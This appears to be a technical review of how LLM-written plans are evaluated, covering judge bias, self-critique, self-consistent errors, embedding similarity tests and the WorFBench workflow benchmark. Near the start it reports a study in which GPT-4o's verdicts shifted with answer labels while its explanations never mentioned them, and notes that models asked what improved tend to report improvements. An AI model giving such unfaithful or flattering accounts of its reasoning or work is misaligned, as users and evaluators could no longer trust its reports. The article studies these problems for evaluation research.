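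The judge is another possible cause. Its prompt labels the first plan "Control" and the last one "Method". Freeman and colleagues randomly swapped which plan came first, but they kept the labels. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Judge Who Never Admits* that labels alone can change a judge's verdicts. When they swapped the labels "new" and "old" between two answers to a factual question, GPT-4o's rate of choosing the first answer changed by 30 percentage points, and its explanations never mentioned the labels.

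The labels can't explain everything, though. Freeman and colleagues tested another method on the same task, with the same judge and labels. This method extracted a list of facts from the prompt and wrote the plan from them. The judge rated the result better in 34 runs and worse in 41. Those plans often omitted requirements such as monitoring and documentation. So the judge could prefer "Control" when "Method" had obvious gaps, but the labels may still have decided which plan it preferred when the two were similar in quality.

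In the runs that stopped at the second plan, the procedure favours neither plan, as long as the similarity score doesn't depend on which plan comes first. If the judge still preferred the second plan by a wide margin in those runs, the cause would have to be in the judging. Giving the label "Method" to the first plan in half of the comparisons would test the effect of the labels directly.

The code may also have done something different from the published description. One prompt has the model describe "what specifically changed or improved" from one plan to the next, which would make more sense for revisions than for independent drafts. The judge's prompt has no place for these summaries, so they shouldn't have affected the verdicts. The summaries are also poor evidence that later plans were better, because a model asked what improved will tend to report improvements.

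Even if the 75 wins were fair, they would not show that the method achieves its stated aim of repeatable results. Showing that would require the 100 returned plans to resemble each other more than the 100 first plans do, and Freeman and colleagues do not report that comparison.

### Criticism instead of repetition

Freeman and colleagues then replaced the similarity rule with self-critique. The model wrote a draft, identified exactly three flaws in it, and rewrote it to correct them. The judge preferred the rewritten plan to the draft in all 10 runs.

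In this method the second plan is an actual revision of the first, so there is a clear way for it to be better. But the judge had preferred the later plan 75% of the time when the model simply tried again. At that rate, ten later plans in a row would be preferred about 6% of the time (0.75 to the power of 10), so the result is weak evidence that criticism works better than repetition. Freeman and colleagues call the ten runs exploratory.

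They also warn that a model reviewing its own work has nothing external to check it against, and the three flaws it finds might all be stylistic. Requiring exactly three flaws prevents an empty review, but it also makes the model invent a third when there are only two and stop at three when there are ten. The rewriting prompt specifies a "polished" and "premium" response, so the judge could favor the rewrite even if the plan is no more workable.

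The 100 runs all used the same prompt, so they show how GPT-5-chat's output varies on that prompt, not how well either method would work on other projects. A person reviewed 20 of the judge's verdicts, but those were for a different method, which added equipment data to a fault-diagnosis prompt.

Self-critique may work better when the model has something specific to check. According to *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025), early attempts to use it for planning gave discouraging results, mainly because models were poor at evaluating their own plans. In the paper's approach, the model checks each action's preconditions against the state at that point in the plan. For plan C, the model would check whether anyone has checked the copy by the time users switch over. A model asked for three flaws might never consider that.

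### Agreeing on the same omission

Independent plans agree when the model tends to do the same thing each time, whether or not that thing is right. Suppose a model leaves security testing out of 90% of its plans for a project that needs it. Two plans will both omit it 81% of the time and both include it only 1% of the time. Asking for more plans doesn't help, because most will have the same gap. Freeman and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and give it as the reason for trying self-critique.

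A model's answers to a factual question can agree with each other and still be wrong. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, took wrong answers from several models and asked each model the same question 15 more times. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 new answers meant the same as the original one. As models got larger, other errors became much less common, but self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly.

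Tan and colleagues then tested a detector that treats variation among answers as a sign of error. They measured it by AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The detector scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors.

Models that reason before answering may be especially likely to repeat their mistakes. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the larger model on a set of 500 mathematics problems, the probability of a match rose from 0.30 to 0.49. Reasoning also made wrong answers rarer, so agreement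 between answers did not become a worse guide to correctness overall. However, the remaining errors were harder to detect by asking the model again.

A model that writes whole plans can also score well on repeatability even when most of its plans fail. *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems* (2025) measured repeatability by running each of ten robot tasks ten times. With no formal checks added, a small Llama model had a highly repeatable success rate but failed 97% of the time.

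One partial remedy is to compare plans from different models. Tan and colleagues found that a larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which one Qwen model made self-consistent errors. If a second model's plans regularly include security testing that the first model's plans omit, a reader can check whether the project needs it. The comparison doesn't show which model is right, and two models can also omit the same task.

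### CheckEmbed

*CheckEmbed* (Besta, Paleari and colleagues, 2024) measures agreement more thoroughly. It asks a model the same question several times, embeds each answer as a whole, and computes the cosine similarity of every pair, so ten answers give 45 similarities. The resulting grid shows whether all the answers agree or a few differ from the rest, and the average and spread of the similarities summarise it. Freeman and colleagues' rule compares fewer pairs, since five plans form ten pairs and it scores at most the four consecutive ones.

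Besta and colleagues tested CheckEmbed on 238 passages based on Wikipedia biographies, in which people had marked each sentence as accurate, slightly inaccurate or seriously inaccurate. Its scores had a rank correlation of up to 0.76 with the passages' accuracy. The best version of SelfCheckGPT, an earlier method that compares answers sentence by sentence, reached 0.74 and took more than 30 times as long. The best LLM judge reached 0.39. CheckEmbed's accuracy levelled off at about eight answers per question.

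Comparing versions with each other works well for biographies. A model that hasn't learned someone's birth date may generate a different one each time, whereas it will repeat a date it has learned. This pattern is less reliable for plans, because a sound step can vary from plan to plan and a bad one can recur.

Besta and colleagues also had a model extract terms and their definitions from legal documents, ten times for each document. For one document, the answers were very similar to each other and to an expert's answer. For another, many pairs of answers had low similarity because some answers were very poor, including some that contained only a single definition. From such cases, they suggest that an average similarity above 0.9 with a standard deviation below 0.05 very probably indicates a good answer. Their example of a confident answer has an average of 0.95 but a standard deviation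 of 0.06, so it would narrowly miss the second threshold.

In the test most relevant to plans, Besta and colleagues asked a model to put between one and ten deliberate mistakes into its summaries of legal articles. The scores fell clearly only with more than five mistakes, although a single mistake was enough in descriptions of scientific topics. A missing CI/CD setup is one gap in a plan with many tasks, so replacing the model's similarity score with embeddings would remove the circularity but might also miss this gap.

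### How similar two plans are by chance

Teams that use a model for planning often change the prompt or move to a newer model, and want to know whether this has changed the plans. Suppose a team generates one plan before the change and one after, and the cosine similarity between them is 0.88. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how similar two plans generated with the same prompt and model would be.

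Answers to the same prompt usually get high similarity scores even when they express different ideas. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured this on answers to open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time. One answer might compare time to a river and another to a thief. Pairs of answers with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. Answers to unrelated prompts had a median of about 0.11. A high score can therefore indicate little beyond the fact that both texts answer the same prompt.

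In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) explain that comparing a single output from before a change with a single output from after it proves little, because a model can produce many different outputs and the difference may be ordinary run-to-run variation. They instead sample several outputs from before and after the change, then compare the similarities within each group with those between the groups.

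A simple version for plans takes four plans from the old prompt and four from the new one. It computes the average similarity of pairs within each group, the average similarity of pairs that cross between the groups, and the gap between the two. With invented numbers, the same 0.88 can lead to opposite conclusions:

| | Within the old group | Within the new group | Between the groups | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
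| Project 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Project 2 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.08 |

In project 1, an old plan is as similar to a new plan as it is to another old one, so there is no sign that the new prompt made a difference. In project 2, plans from the same prompt are nearly identical, so a similarity of 0.88 is unusually low.

### The shuffling test

A gap can also arise by luck, especially with only eight plans. The shuffling test, or permutation test, estimates how often luck alone would produce a gap this large. If the new prompt had no effect, the labels "old" and "new" would be arbitrary, and any other division of the plans into two groups would be just as likely to produce a large gap. The evaluator therefore shuffles the labels many times and counts how often the gap is at least as large as the original.

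Eight plans can form two groups of four in 35 ways. Suppose for simplicity that in project 2 every pair within a group has a similarity of 0.96 and every pair between groups 0.88. The real division then has a gap of 0.08. Another 16 divisions swap one old plan with one new plan, which reduces the gap to 0.01. The remaining 18 put two old and two new plans in each group, which makes the gap slightly negative. Only the real division reaches 0.08, so the p-value is 1/35, or about 0.03. If every pair in project 1 has a similarity of 0.88, all 35 divisions have a gap of zero, and the p-value is 1.

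The number of plans limits how low the p-value can go. Six plans can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so with three plans per prompt the p-value can't be lower than 0.10, however different the plans are. Larger samples have too many possible splits to try them all, so the evaluator uses random shuffles instead. Rauba and colleagues compute the p-value as (1 + the number of shuffles that match or exceed the original result) / (1 + the number of shuffles). If 4 out of 999 shuffles do so, the p-value is 5/1000, or 0.005.

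Shuffling the plans rather than the similarity scores is important because each plan belongs to several pairs, so one strange plan lowers many scores at once. Treating those scores as independent would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

Rauba and colleagues applied their version of the test to GPT-4's answers to a healthcare question. They measured how much the whole distribution of similarities within groups differs from the distribution between groups, rather than the gap between the averages. Telling GPT-4 to answer as a doctor gave a difference of 0.22, and telling it to answer as a comedian gave 0.32, but only the comedian's result was statistically significant. Without the shuffled results, a reader could easily have mistaken the 0.22 for an effect of the role.

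Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, used a similar test to detect when a company hosting a model had changed it. They sampled many short answers to a fixed set of prompts, added up the differences over all the prompts, and shuffled the answers separately within each prompt. In controlled trials, the first check after each change detected a new model family, a new version, different software for running the model, and lower numerical precision. A small reduction in temperature, the setting that controls randomness, took 18 checks to detect.

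They also found that the same model can behave differently depending on who hosts it. In November 2025, almost every check of Kimi-K2 at one hosting company detected a change, while the version hosted by the model's developer stayed stable throughout. A team that collects its old plans in March and its new ones in June could therefore mistake a change at the host for an effect of its new prompt. The team can avoid this by generating both sets over the same period, alternating between the old prompt and the new one.

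### What a detected change means

A low p-value is evidence that the plans have changed, but not that they have improved. Adding a check before users switch over can produce a low p-value, and so can removing one. Paraphrasing the prompt can also shift the answers a little. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared answers to 30 prompts with answers to paraphrases of them, and found that the similarity was about 0.04 lower. With enough samples, the test could detect a shift that small, so an evaluator should report the size of the gap along with the p-value, and read some of the plans.

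A high p-value doesn't show that the plans are the same. Rauba and colleagues note that the test detects only differences that affect the similarity score. If a new prompt makes the model drop one short safety step from every plan, embeddings of whole plans may barely change. Embedding each step separately, or recording whether each plan contains every required step, would make the test more sensitive to such omissions.

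If the evaluator can measure quality directly, the test can use those measurements instead of similarities. *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) takes the same precaution against run-to-run variation when it compares models that write plans for programming problems. It generates three independent plans for each problem, has another model write code from each, and averages the results instead of picking a favourable one.

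## Student physics answers: whether similar embeddings mean equal correctness

Exam answers can show whether texts with similar embeddings are equally correct, because people have already graded them. *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions* (Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer, 2026) uses 992 solutions to four problems, written by 252 students in a thermodynamics exam at ETH Zurich.

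Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer used GPT-5.4 to turn the scanned pages into text in five ways, from a literal transcription to a structured description of each student's formulas, results, diagrams and apparent method. They told it not to correct or grade anything. They then embedded every text in nine ways, using OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, six variants of Jina Embeddings v4 and two Qwen language models specialised in mathematics.

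The main reason to use embeddings here is to save computation. The solutions form 122,525 pairs that answer the same problem, and a language model would otherwise have to read every pair. With embeddings, a model processes each solution once, and the pairs can then be compared with simple arithmetic.

Pairs of answers with the most similar embeddings differed in score almost as much as random pairs did, so similar embeddings did not mean equal correctness. The rank correlation between similarity and closeness in score, which would be 1 if more similar pairs always had closer scores, was at most 0.198 for structured descriptions and 0.142 for literal transcriptions.

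Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer acknowledge that total scores are an imperfect measure. Two students can each earn half the points for different halves of a problem, so solutions with equal scores aren't necessarily similar. But this doesn't explain why highly similar solutions had such different scores.

They also grouped the solutions with hierarchical clustering, which starts with each solution on its own and repeatedly merges the most similar groups. They tried every number of groups from 2 to 80 and counted only groups of at least five students. In the best configuration, scores within a group had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, and the highest and lowest were about 7 points apart on average.

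Even this result is optimistic, because the number of groups was chosen using the scores, which an ungraded exam wouldn't have. The best configuration averaged 47 groups per problem, or about five students per group, so even small groups contained clearly better and worse solutions.

### The Carnot test

To find out what the similarities reflected, Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer wrote 20 statements about a Carnot engine, an idealised engine that turns heat into work as efficiently as physics allows. It takes heat Q_H from a hot reservoir at temperature T_H, releases some of it to a cold reservoir at T_C, and does work equal to Q_H × (1 − T_C/T_H), with temperatures in kelvin.

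Five of the statements are correct and express this relation in different wording. Each has three variants with almost the same wording but a conceptual flaw. The flaws matter, as a calculation for an engine that takes in 1,000 joules between reservoirs at 500 and 300 kelvin shows:

| Version | Share of heat turned into work | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 − T_C/T_H | 400 J |
| Temperatures in Celsius | 1 − T_C/T_H | about 880 J |
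| Ratio reversed | 1 − T_H/T_C | −667 J |
| Released heat mistaken for work | T_C/T_H | 600 J |

The embeddings from text-embedding-3-large grouped the statements by wording. Embeddings that captured the physics would have grouped them by correctness or by flaw. The clearest plot shows five clusters, each containing one correct statement and its three flawed variants, so the correct statements were closer to their own flawed variants than to each other. Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer compare this to how novices tend to sort physics problems by surface features, while experts sort them by principle.

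The test is small and used one embedding model, and its results are two-dimensional layouts rather than similarity values. It was also designed to be hard, because each flawed variant shares nearly all its wording with a correct statement, while the correct statements have much less wording in common.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, measured how much such a design matters, using short texts and nine embedding configurations. When texts with the opposite meaning had similar wording and texts with the same meaning had different wording, the AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 comparisons, meaning that every opposite scored higher than every text that agreed. When Frias balanced the amount of shared wording, the AUROC ranged from 0.44 to 0.82. The Carnot result is therefore good evidence that wording outweighs correctness, but not that embeddings contain no information about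 correctness.

However, the unbalanced design is close to what evaluators encounter in practice. Reversing an instruction usually requires changing only a word or two, while restating it faithfully can replace most of the words. In Frias's data, word overlap with the original (shared words divided by all the words in either text) was about 0.72 for natural reversals and 0.06 for full restatements.

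### Why wording outweighs correctness

Developers usually train embedding models on pairs of related texts, such as a question and a passage that answers it. Training moves the embeddings of related texts closer together and those of unrelated texts further apart. Most unrelated texts are on different topics, so a model can do well by recognising the topic and seldom needs to register a "not" or a number. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, similarly suggest that models handle numbers poorly because training focuses on the overall similarity of sentences and paragraphs.

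An embedding can record a flaw and still produce a high cosine similarity. *Perceptual Reality Transformer* (2025) uses vectors to argue that a small component that reverses the meaning can affect the similarity less than a large component that reflects the wording. As an invented example, suppose an embedding has three numbers, for subject, wording and correctness. Correct statement 1 is (10, 3, 1) and its flawed variant is (10, 3, −1). Correct statement 2 is (10, −3, 1) and its flawed variant is (10, −3, −1).

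| Compared with correct statement 1 | Cosine similarity | After mean-centring |
|---|---|---|
| Its own flawed variant | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Correct statement 2 | 0.84 | −0.80 |
| Flawed variant of statement 2 | 0.82 | −1.00 |

All the ordinary similarities are high because the statements share a subject, so their embeddings have a large component in the same direction. In some models, even the embeddings of unrelated texts lie within a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy, which inflates cosine similarities in general. But *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (2026) checked one sentence-embedding model and found similarities of only about 0.30 to 0.40 between unrelated explanations.

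Mean-centring subtracts the average embedding of a set from each embedding in it. In the example the average is (10, 0, 0), so centring removes the subject component and spreads the similarities out. But correct statement 1 is still closest to its flawed variant, because centring doesn't make correctness count for more than wording.

This helps explain why centring sharpened the wording clusters in the Carnot test but barely changed the exam correlations. For the structured descriptions and the larger Qwen model, the correlation was 0.198 without centring and 0.189 with it.

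### Formulas and ROC curves

Bleckmann and Tschisgale (2025), in *Handling Symbolic Language in Student Texts*, tested six embedding models on 100 formulas from German students' answers. They paired each formula with a correct and an incorrect translation into words. For example, they paired "V=AXT" with "velocity equals acceleration times time" and "velocity is constant". Where a formula clearly expressed one physical concept, they also paired it with that concept and with a related but wrong one, such as conservation of momentum instead of conservation of energy.

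They used ROC curves to measure how well cosine similarity separates correct pairs from incorrect ones. For any similarity threshold, the true positive rate is the share of correct pairs that score above it, and the false positive rate is the share of incorrect pairs that do. If 80% of correct pairs and 50% of incorrect pairs score above 0.6, that threshold gives the point (0.5, 0.8) on the curve. Lowering the threshold traces the rest of the curve, and the area under the whole curve is the AUROC.

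OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large did best, with an AUROC of 0.73 for translations and 0.74 for concepts. The next best models reached 0.64 and 0.58, and some were no better than guessing. Bleckmann and Tschisgale regard these results as a lower bound because they removed the formulas from the surrounding sentences.

The correct translation of a formula scored higher than the incorrect translation of the same formula 91% of the time with text-embedding-3-large, and between 41% and 71% of the time with the other five models. The best model worked well for choosing between two translations but much worse for judging them with one threshold for all formulas, presumably because some formulas get higher similarities than others regardless of the text. Plan evaluations that apply one similarity threshold to every step could have the same problem.

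Bleckmann and Tschisgale also compared every formula with an irrelevant text, "apple pie recipe", and only three of the six models gave it noticeably lower similarity scores than the physics texts.

In a separate test, a classifier trained to predict human ratings of students' answers from the embeddings agreed with those ratings at an average kappa of 0.72 for answers in plain words and 0.60 for answers containing symbols. The ratings covered both correctness and detail, so embeddings contain information about the quality of an answer, but extracting it took a classifier trained on rated answers.

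### Negation, numbers and word order in newer models

Some embedding models now handle negation fairly well, but tests from 2025 and 2026 still find serious weaknesses with numbers and word order.

The strongest two configurations in Frias's study distinguished reversals from paraphrases with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90 when both shared about as many words with the original, though each comparison used only ten pairs of each kind. Frias also tested a working system's check for rewritten instructions that no longer meant the same. It flagged none of 56 harmful changes. One of them changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96, while the check flagged only scores below 0.60. The scores were an even worse guide when "must" became "should" or a quantity changed than when an instruction was negated.

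*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models in more than 275 languages. Each test used an English sentence, its translation, and a copy of the English sentence with one aspect of the meaning changed. A model passed if it placed the translation closer to the original than to the altered sentence. *ALEE* made the alterations with the method from *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025), which converts a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, edits the graph and turns it back into text. One edit turns "the snake bites the tiger" into "the tiger bites the snake".

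The best model passed 84% to 90% of the time, depending on the dataset, where guessing would give 50%. Negation was the easiest change to detect, while swapped roles, antonyms and more general terms were harder. Newer models weren't reliably better. Qwen3-Embedding-8B averaged 80%, while LaBSE, an older and much smaller model, averaged 88%. Neither of the two Jina v5 models beat Jina v3. These averages include many languages with little training data, so they probably understate performance on English.

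Deng and colleagues tested how well embeddings capture numbers by checking whether the embedding of a question such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" was closer to that of "Investor Alice owns a 20% stake" or to that of the same sentence with 5%. Thirteen models averaged 54% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Qwen3-Embedding-8B also scored 54% on the basic version with whole numbers, but 70% when the numbers were percentages.

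Word order is difficult for similar reasons. In *Computation Over Geometry*, Jiaqi Deng (2026) tested sentence pairs that share nearly all their words but only sometimes have the same meaning. Dedicated embedding models mostly had an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.65, and the best reached 0.70. The test did not include newer embedding models such as Qwen3-Embedding. When Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters were given both sentences together, a simple classifier on their internal states reached about 0.90 to 0.96. For several other language models in that size range, it reached about 0.76 to 0.89.

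Training embedding models on such pairs raised their AUROC to between 0.87 and 0.93 but made them worse at other tasks. On a standard test of sentence similarity, their rank correlation with human ratings fell from between 0.87 and 0.90 to about 0.61.

### From answers to plans

The exam's correlation of 0.198 does not show how well similarity would predict whether a plan works. Graders gave partial credit for each solution, whereas one bad step can make a whole plan fail. The Carnot statements also differ from plans because each is a single sentence rather than a sequence of actions.

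As with the physics answers, a small edit can make a plan much worse. In the database example, adding "even" before "if" makes the step "switch users over if the copy matches" dangerous. Keeping the old server for 3 hours instead of 30 days changes little of the text but removes most of the protection. Plan C is risky only because two steps are swapped.

Small edits are also harder to detect in longer texts, such as whole plans. In Michail and colleagues' tests, accuracy fell by about 15% from single sentences to paragraphs in which only one sentence had been changed. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares a long sentence saying that funding "may be available" with a version saying that it "may very well be available". Their similarity was 0.96, and negating one of the two raised it to 0.98.

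Embedding each step separately should make a changed word or quantity easier to detect, but not the swap in plan C.

Correct plans can also differ in meaning, unlike the five correct statements in the Carnot test, which all express the same relation. An embedding that captured meaning perfectly would place those statements together. Plan B is just as sound as plan A but uses a different method, so even that embedding would give it a lower similarity.

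The case for using embeddings to save computation is also weaker here. Comparing every pair among hundreds of plans takes many language model calls, but comparing one candidate with one reference plan takes only one.

Embeddings remain useful for finding and grouping texts on the same subject. In *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026), the best embedding model for clustering scored 66.7, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best large language model in the comparison, scored 66.6. Rewording also has a fairly small effect on embeddings' performance in such general tasks. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) paraphrased the test texts or changed their style, and average scores fell from 70 by about 2 to 6 points.

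*Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) corrects for negation without giving up these strengths, by re-weighting embeddings for tasks where negation matters and leaving them unchanged for grouping by topic.

Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer recommend embeddings for browsing large sets of solutions, choosing examples and finding unusual solutions for people to review. An evaluator with 200 plans for moving a database could use embeddings to pick out the plans that use replication or the few that differ from the rest. An unusual plan might contain a serious mistake or a better method, so someone would have to read it to find out.

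## WorFBench: matching a workflow's steps and structure to a reference

Embeddings can help find steps in two plans that deal with the same thing, even though they are a poor guide to correctness. *Benchmarking Agentic Workflow Generation* (Qiao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses them to match steps, and compares order and dependencies with exact algorithms. Its benchmark, WorFBench, gives a model a task and a list of available actions. The model lists the steps and then the dependencies between them.

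The test set has 2,146 tasks of four kinds. Some require calling software functions, and some are reasoning problems. In "embodied" tasks, an agent acts in an environment such as a simulated household, an online shop or a computer's operating system. The rest are everyday tasks from wikiHow, such as packing a carry-on bag for a long flight. The workflows average about four steps.

### Reference workflows written from known solutions

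Qiao and colleagues took their tasks from existing datasets that already contained solutions. The work left for GPT-4 depended on the kind of task:

- For function calls, the datasets gave the correct calls. GPT-4 reconstructed the reasoning behind each call and, once the call had run, summarised it as one step.
- For embodied tasks, GPT-4 condensed the record of a successful attempt into steps, following handwritten examples for each type of task.
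- For reasoning problems and wikiHow tasks, the datasets already had steps, so GPT-4 didn't write any.

GPT-4 then drew the arrows for every task. The prompt contained the task, the numbered steps and two worked examples, but not the original solution.

Two automatic filters followed. The first, for function calls, used each step as a search query over the available functions and discarded the task if the search found a different function from the one in the solution. This removed 15.36% of the data.

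The second filter put the steps in an order that respected the arrows, always taking the lowest-numbered step available, and discarded the task if the result differed from the original numbering. It removed 29.77%. This filter catches only arrows that point from a later step to an earlier one. If a graph has none, the lowest-numbered available step is always the next on the list, so the graph passes even if it has missing or unnecessary arrows.

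Five volunteers then checked the test set for step size, logical order and task quality. Qiao and colleagues split the data into five parts, apparently one per volunteer, and report no measure of whether two people would agree about the same workflow.

The automatic filter can let through unnecessary constraints on the order of steps. In an example from Qiao and colleagues' conference slides, the workflow for grilled chicken wings has an arrow from "rinse and dry the wings" to "preheat the grill". A cook can preheat the grill before drying the wings, and many would, to save time. Putting the steps in that order would lower both of WorFBench's scores from 1 to 0.88.

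### Pairing the steps

The scoring method, WorFEval, embeds every step with a Sentence-BERT model, which is trained to embed whole sentences. It computes the cosine similarity between each candidate step and each reference step, and ignores pairs with a similarity below 0.6.

WorFEval then chooses the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose reference step 1 has a similarity of 0.90 with candidate step X and 0.85 with Y, while reference step 2 has 0.80 with X and only 0.30 with Y. Greedy matching, which PG2S uses, would pair step 1 with X and leave step 2 unmatched. WorFEval pairs step 1 with Y and step 2 with X, for a total of 1.65.

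The scores still depend on the threshold for matching steps. *WorkflowPerturb* (Kanda, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) applies a threshold of 0.8 to workflows from WorFBench's training set and finds that rewording alone can lower the structural scores. With a threshold of 0.6, more reworded steps count as matches, but a wrong step on the right subject is also more likely to count as one.

### Scoring the chain and the graph

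The chain score measures order. WorFEval replaces each matched candidate step with its partner's position in the reference. It then finds the longest increasing subsequence, the longest series of positions that rises from left to right, with gaps allowed. For the positions 1, 4, 2, 3, the longest such subsequence is 1, 2, 3, so the length is 3. The chain F1 uses this length as the number of matching steps.

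With a single reference order, this is the same calculation as the longest common subsequence that Huang and colleagues used for household robots. WorFEval improves on this by repeating the calculation for different orders that the reference's arrows permit and keeping the best result. To save time, it tries at most 20 orders, which covers every permitted order for 96% of the test workflows. Four independent steps have 24 possible orders, so a valid plan in one of the four untried orders would score 0.75.

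The graph score measures dependencies using the maximum common induced subgraph, which is the largest set of matched steps that have exactly the same arrows between them in both workflows. If the set contains k steps, the graph F1 is 2k divided by the total number of steps in the two workflows.

Neither score can handle choices or loops, because WorFBench assumes that every step in a workflow must be carried out. For example, it cannot properly represent a plan that restores the backup only if the copy fails.

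### The e-mail example

One task in the paper is to check whether two e-mail addresses are disposable and get the MX record for each, which names the server that receives mail for the address's domain. The reference has four steps:

1. Check whether the admin address is disposable.
2. Check whether the manager address is disposable.
3. Get the MX record for the admin address.
4. Get the MX record for the manager address.

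The reference workflow's arrows run from 1 to 3 and from 2 to 4, so either address can come first. Suppose a candidate merges the two checks into one step, which has arrows to both lookups and matches step 1. The candidate's steps then have positions 1, 3 and 4, which are in increasing order. Precision is 3/3, recall is 3/4, and the chain F1 is 0.86.

The graph score is lower because the set can't contain both the merged check and the manager lookup. The candidate has an arrow from the first to the second, but the reference has no arrow from step 1 to step 4. The largest set therefore has two steps, which gives a precision of 2/3, a recall of 2/4 and a graph F1 of 0.57.

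The same calculation for other plans, leaving out the markers for the start and end of a workflow, gives these scores:

| Candidate workflow | Would do the job | Chain F1 | Graph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference steps and arrows, listed as 2, 1, 4, 3 | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two checks merged | Yes | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Four steps one after another | Yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Four steps all at once | Yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
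| Manager lookup left out | No | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The only plan that fails the task has the second-highest graph score. Omitting a step leaves only that step unmatched, while a different but workable set of arrows can halve the score.

WorFEval accepts the reordering in the first row, which KAS would have penalised. But the acceptable orders depend on the arrows that GPT-4 drew. In this task, an MX lookup doesn't depend on the result of the disposable check, so doing all four steps at once is arguably the best plan in the table.

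The penalty for merging the checks is partly deliberate, because Qiao and colleagues ask for the smallest executable steps. Software that makes one function call per step would need the checks to be separate, though a person following the plan would not.

### Other methods and extra steps

The score of a plan that uses a different method from the reference depends on whether its steps happen to have embeddings similar to those of the reference steps. Suppose the reference is plan A for moving the database, written as a chain of four steps. With the similarities invented earlier for plans A and B, three pairs of steps have a similarity above 0.6 and appear in the same order in both plans, so plan B gets 0.75 on both the chain and graph scores. Plan C, which checks the copy too late, gets 0.75 on the chain score and 0.50 on the graph score.

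These scores rank the plans better than the word and step counts did, since plan B, which is sound, beats the risky plan C on one score and ties it on the other. But as with the simpler F1, raising the threshold to 0.75 lowers both of plan B's scores to 0.50, so it ties plan C on the graph score and falls below it on the chain score.

Harmless extra steps also lower the graph score more than the chain score. Suppose a candidate follows plan A but adds "warn users" between checking the copy and switching users over. Its chain F1 is 0.89, but its graph F1 is 0.67, because without a direct arrow from the check to the switch, those two steps can't both belong to the common set.

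*RobustFlow* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing which steps can be reached from which others, so a direct arrow can match a path through several steps. Its graph score for the plan with the added warning would be 1. The paper uses the score to test whether a model writes the same workflow when someone rephrases the request, so the reference is the workflow the model wrote for the original wording.

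### Scores of 2024 models

Qiao and colleagues tested models from 2024 and earlier, so the results don't show how current models perform. They gave every model two worked examples. In a separate test, they gave some of the models the reference steps and asked only for the arrows between them. The scores are F1 values out of 100.

| Model and tasks | Chain | Graph | Graph, with reference steps supplied |
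|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, average | 67.3 | 52.5 | 74.6 |
| Claude 3.5, average | 66.7 | 52.5 | 75.7 |
| GPT-4, everyday tasks | 56.3 | 36.4 | 59.4 |
| Claude 3.5, everyday tasks | 61.3 | 42.9 | 62.1 |

Claude 3.5 was the best model on everyday tasks. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did best on reasoning problems, but its overall averages of 66.7 and 51.6 were no better than GPT-4's.

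Every model scored lower on graphs than on chains, by 14 to 20 points on average. Qiao and colleagues conclude that planning a graph is harder than planning a sequence. That may be true, but the graph score is also stricter. In the e-mail example, a workable plan that does the steps one after another gets full marks on the chain but half marks on the graph. A model that often drew workable arrows that differed from the reference would therefore show a gap even if it had no particular weakness in planning dependencies.

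### Error or legitimate difference

GPT-4 was given a solution when it helped write the reference workflows, but not when it was tested. Qiao and colleagues treat its scores as evidence that models are far from expert planners, but valid workflows also lose points when they differ from the reference.

GPT-4's average graph score was 47.5 points short of perfect, and supplying the reference steps recovered 22 of those points. GPT-4 lost those 22 points because its own steps differed from the reference, through a mix of real omissions and differences in wording, granularity and method.

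The remaining 25 points concern only the arrows. GPT-4 had no disadvantage here, because GPT-4 had also drawn the reference arrows, using only the task and steps. It was doing nearly the same job a second time and got a different result. Some of the disagreement may come from different examples in the prompt or a different version of GPT-4, and the volunteers may have discarded some of the worst graphs. But when a model can't reproduce its own arrows from the same information, it is hard to call all of the disagreement planning error. GPT-4 scored only 59.4 against these arrows on everyday tasks, where it is least clear which steps depend on which.

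For the everyday tasks, wikiHow has no list of available actions, so Qiao and colleagues made one by mixing the reference steps with similar actions from a library. Models could therefore see the reference steps, so differences in wording are less likely to explain low scores. However, some of the added actions may also have been sensible for the task, and a model would lose points for choosing one.

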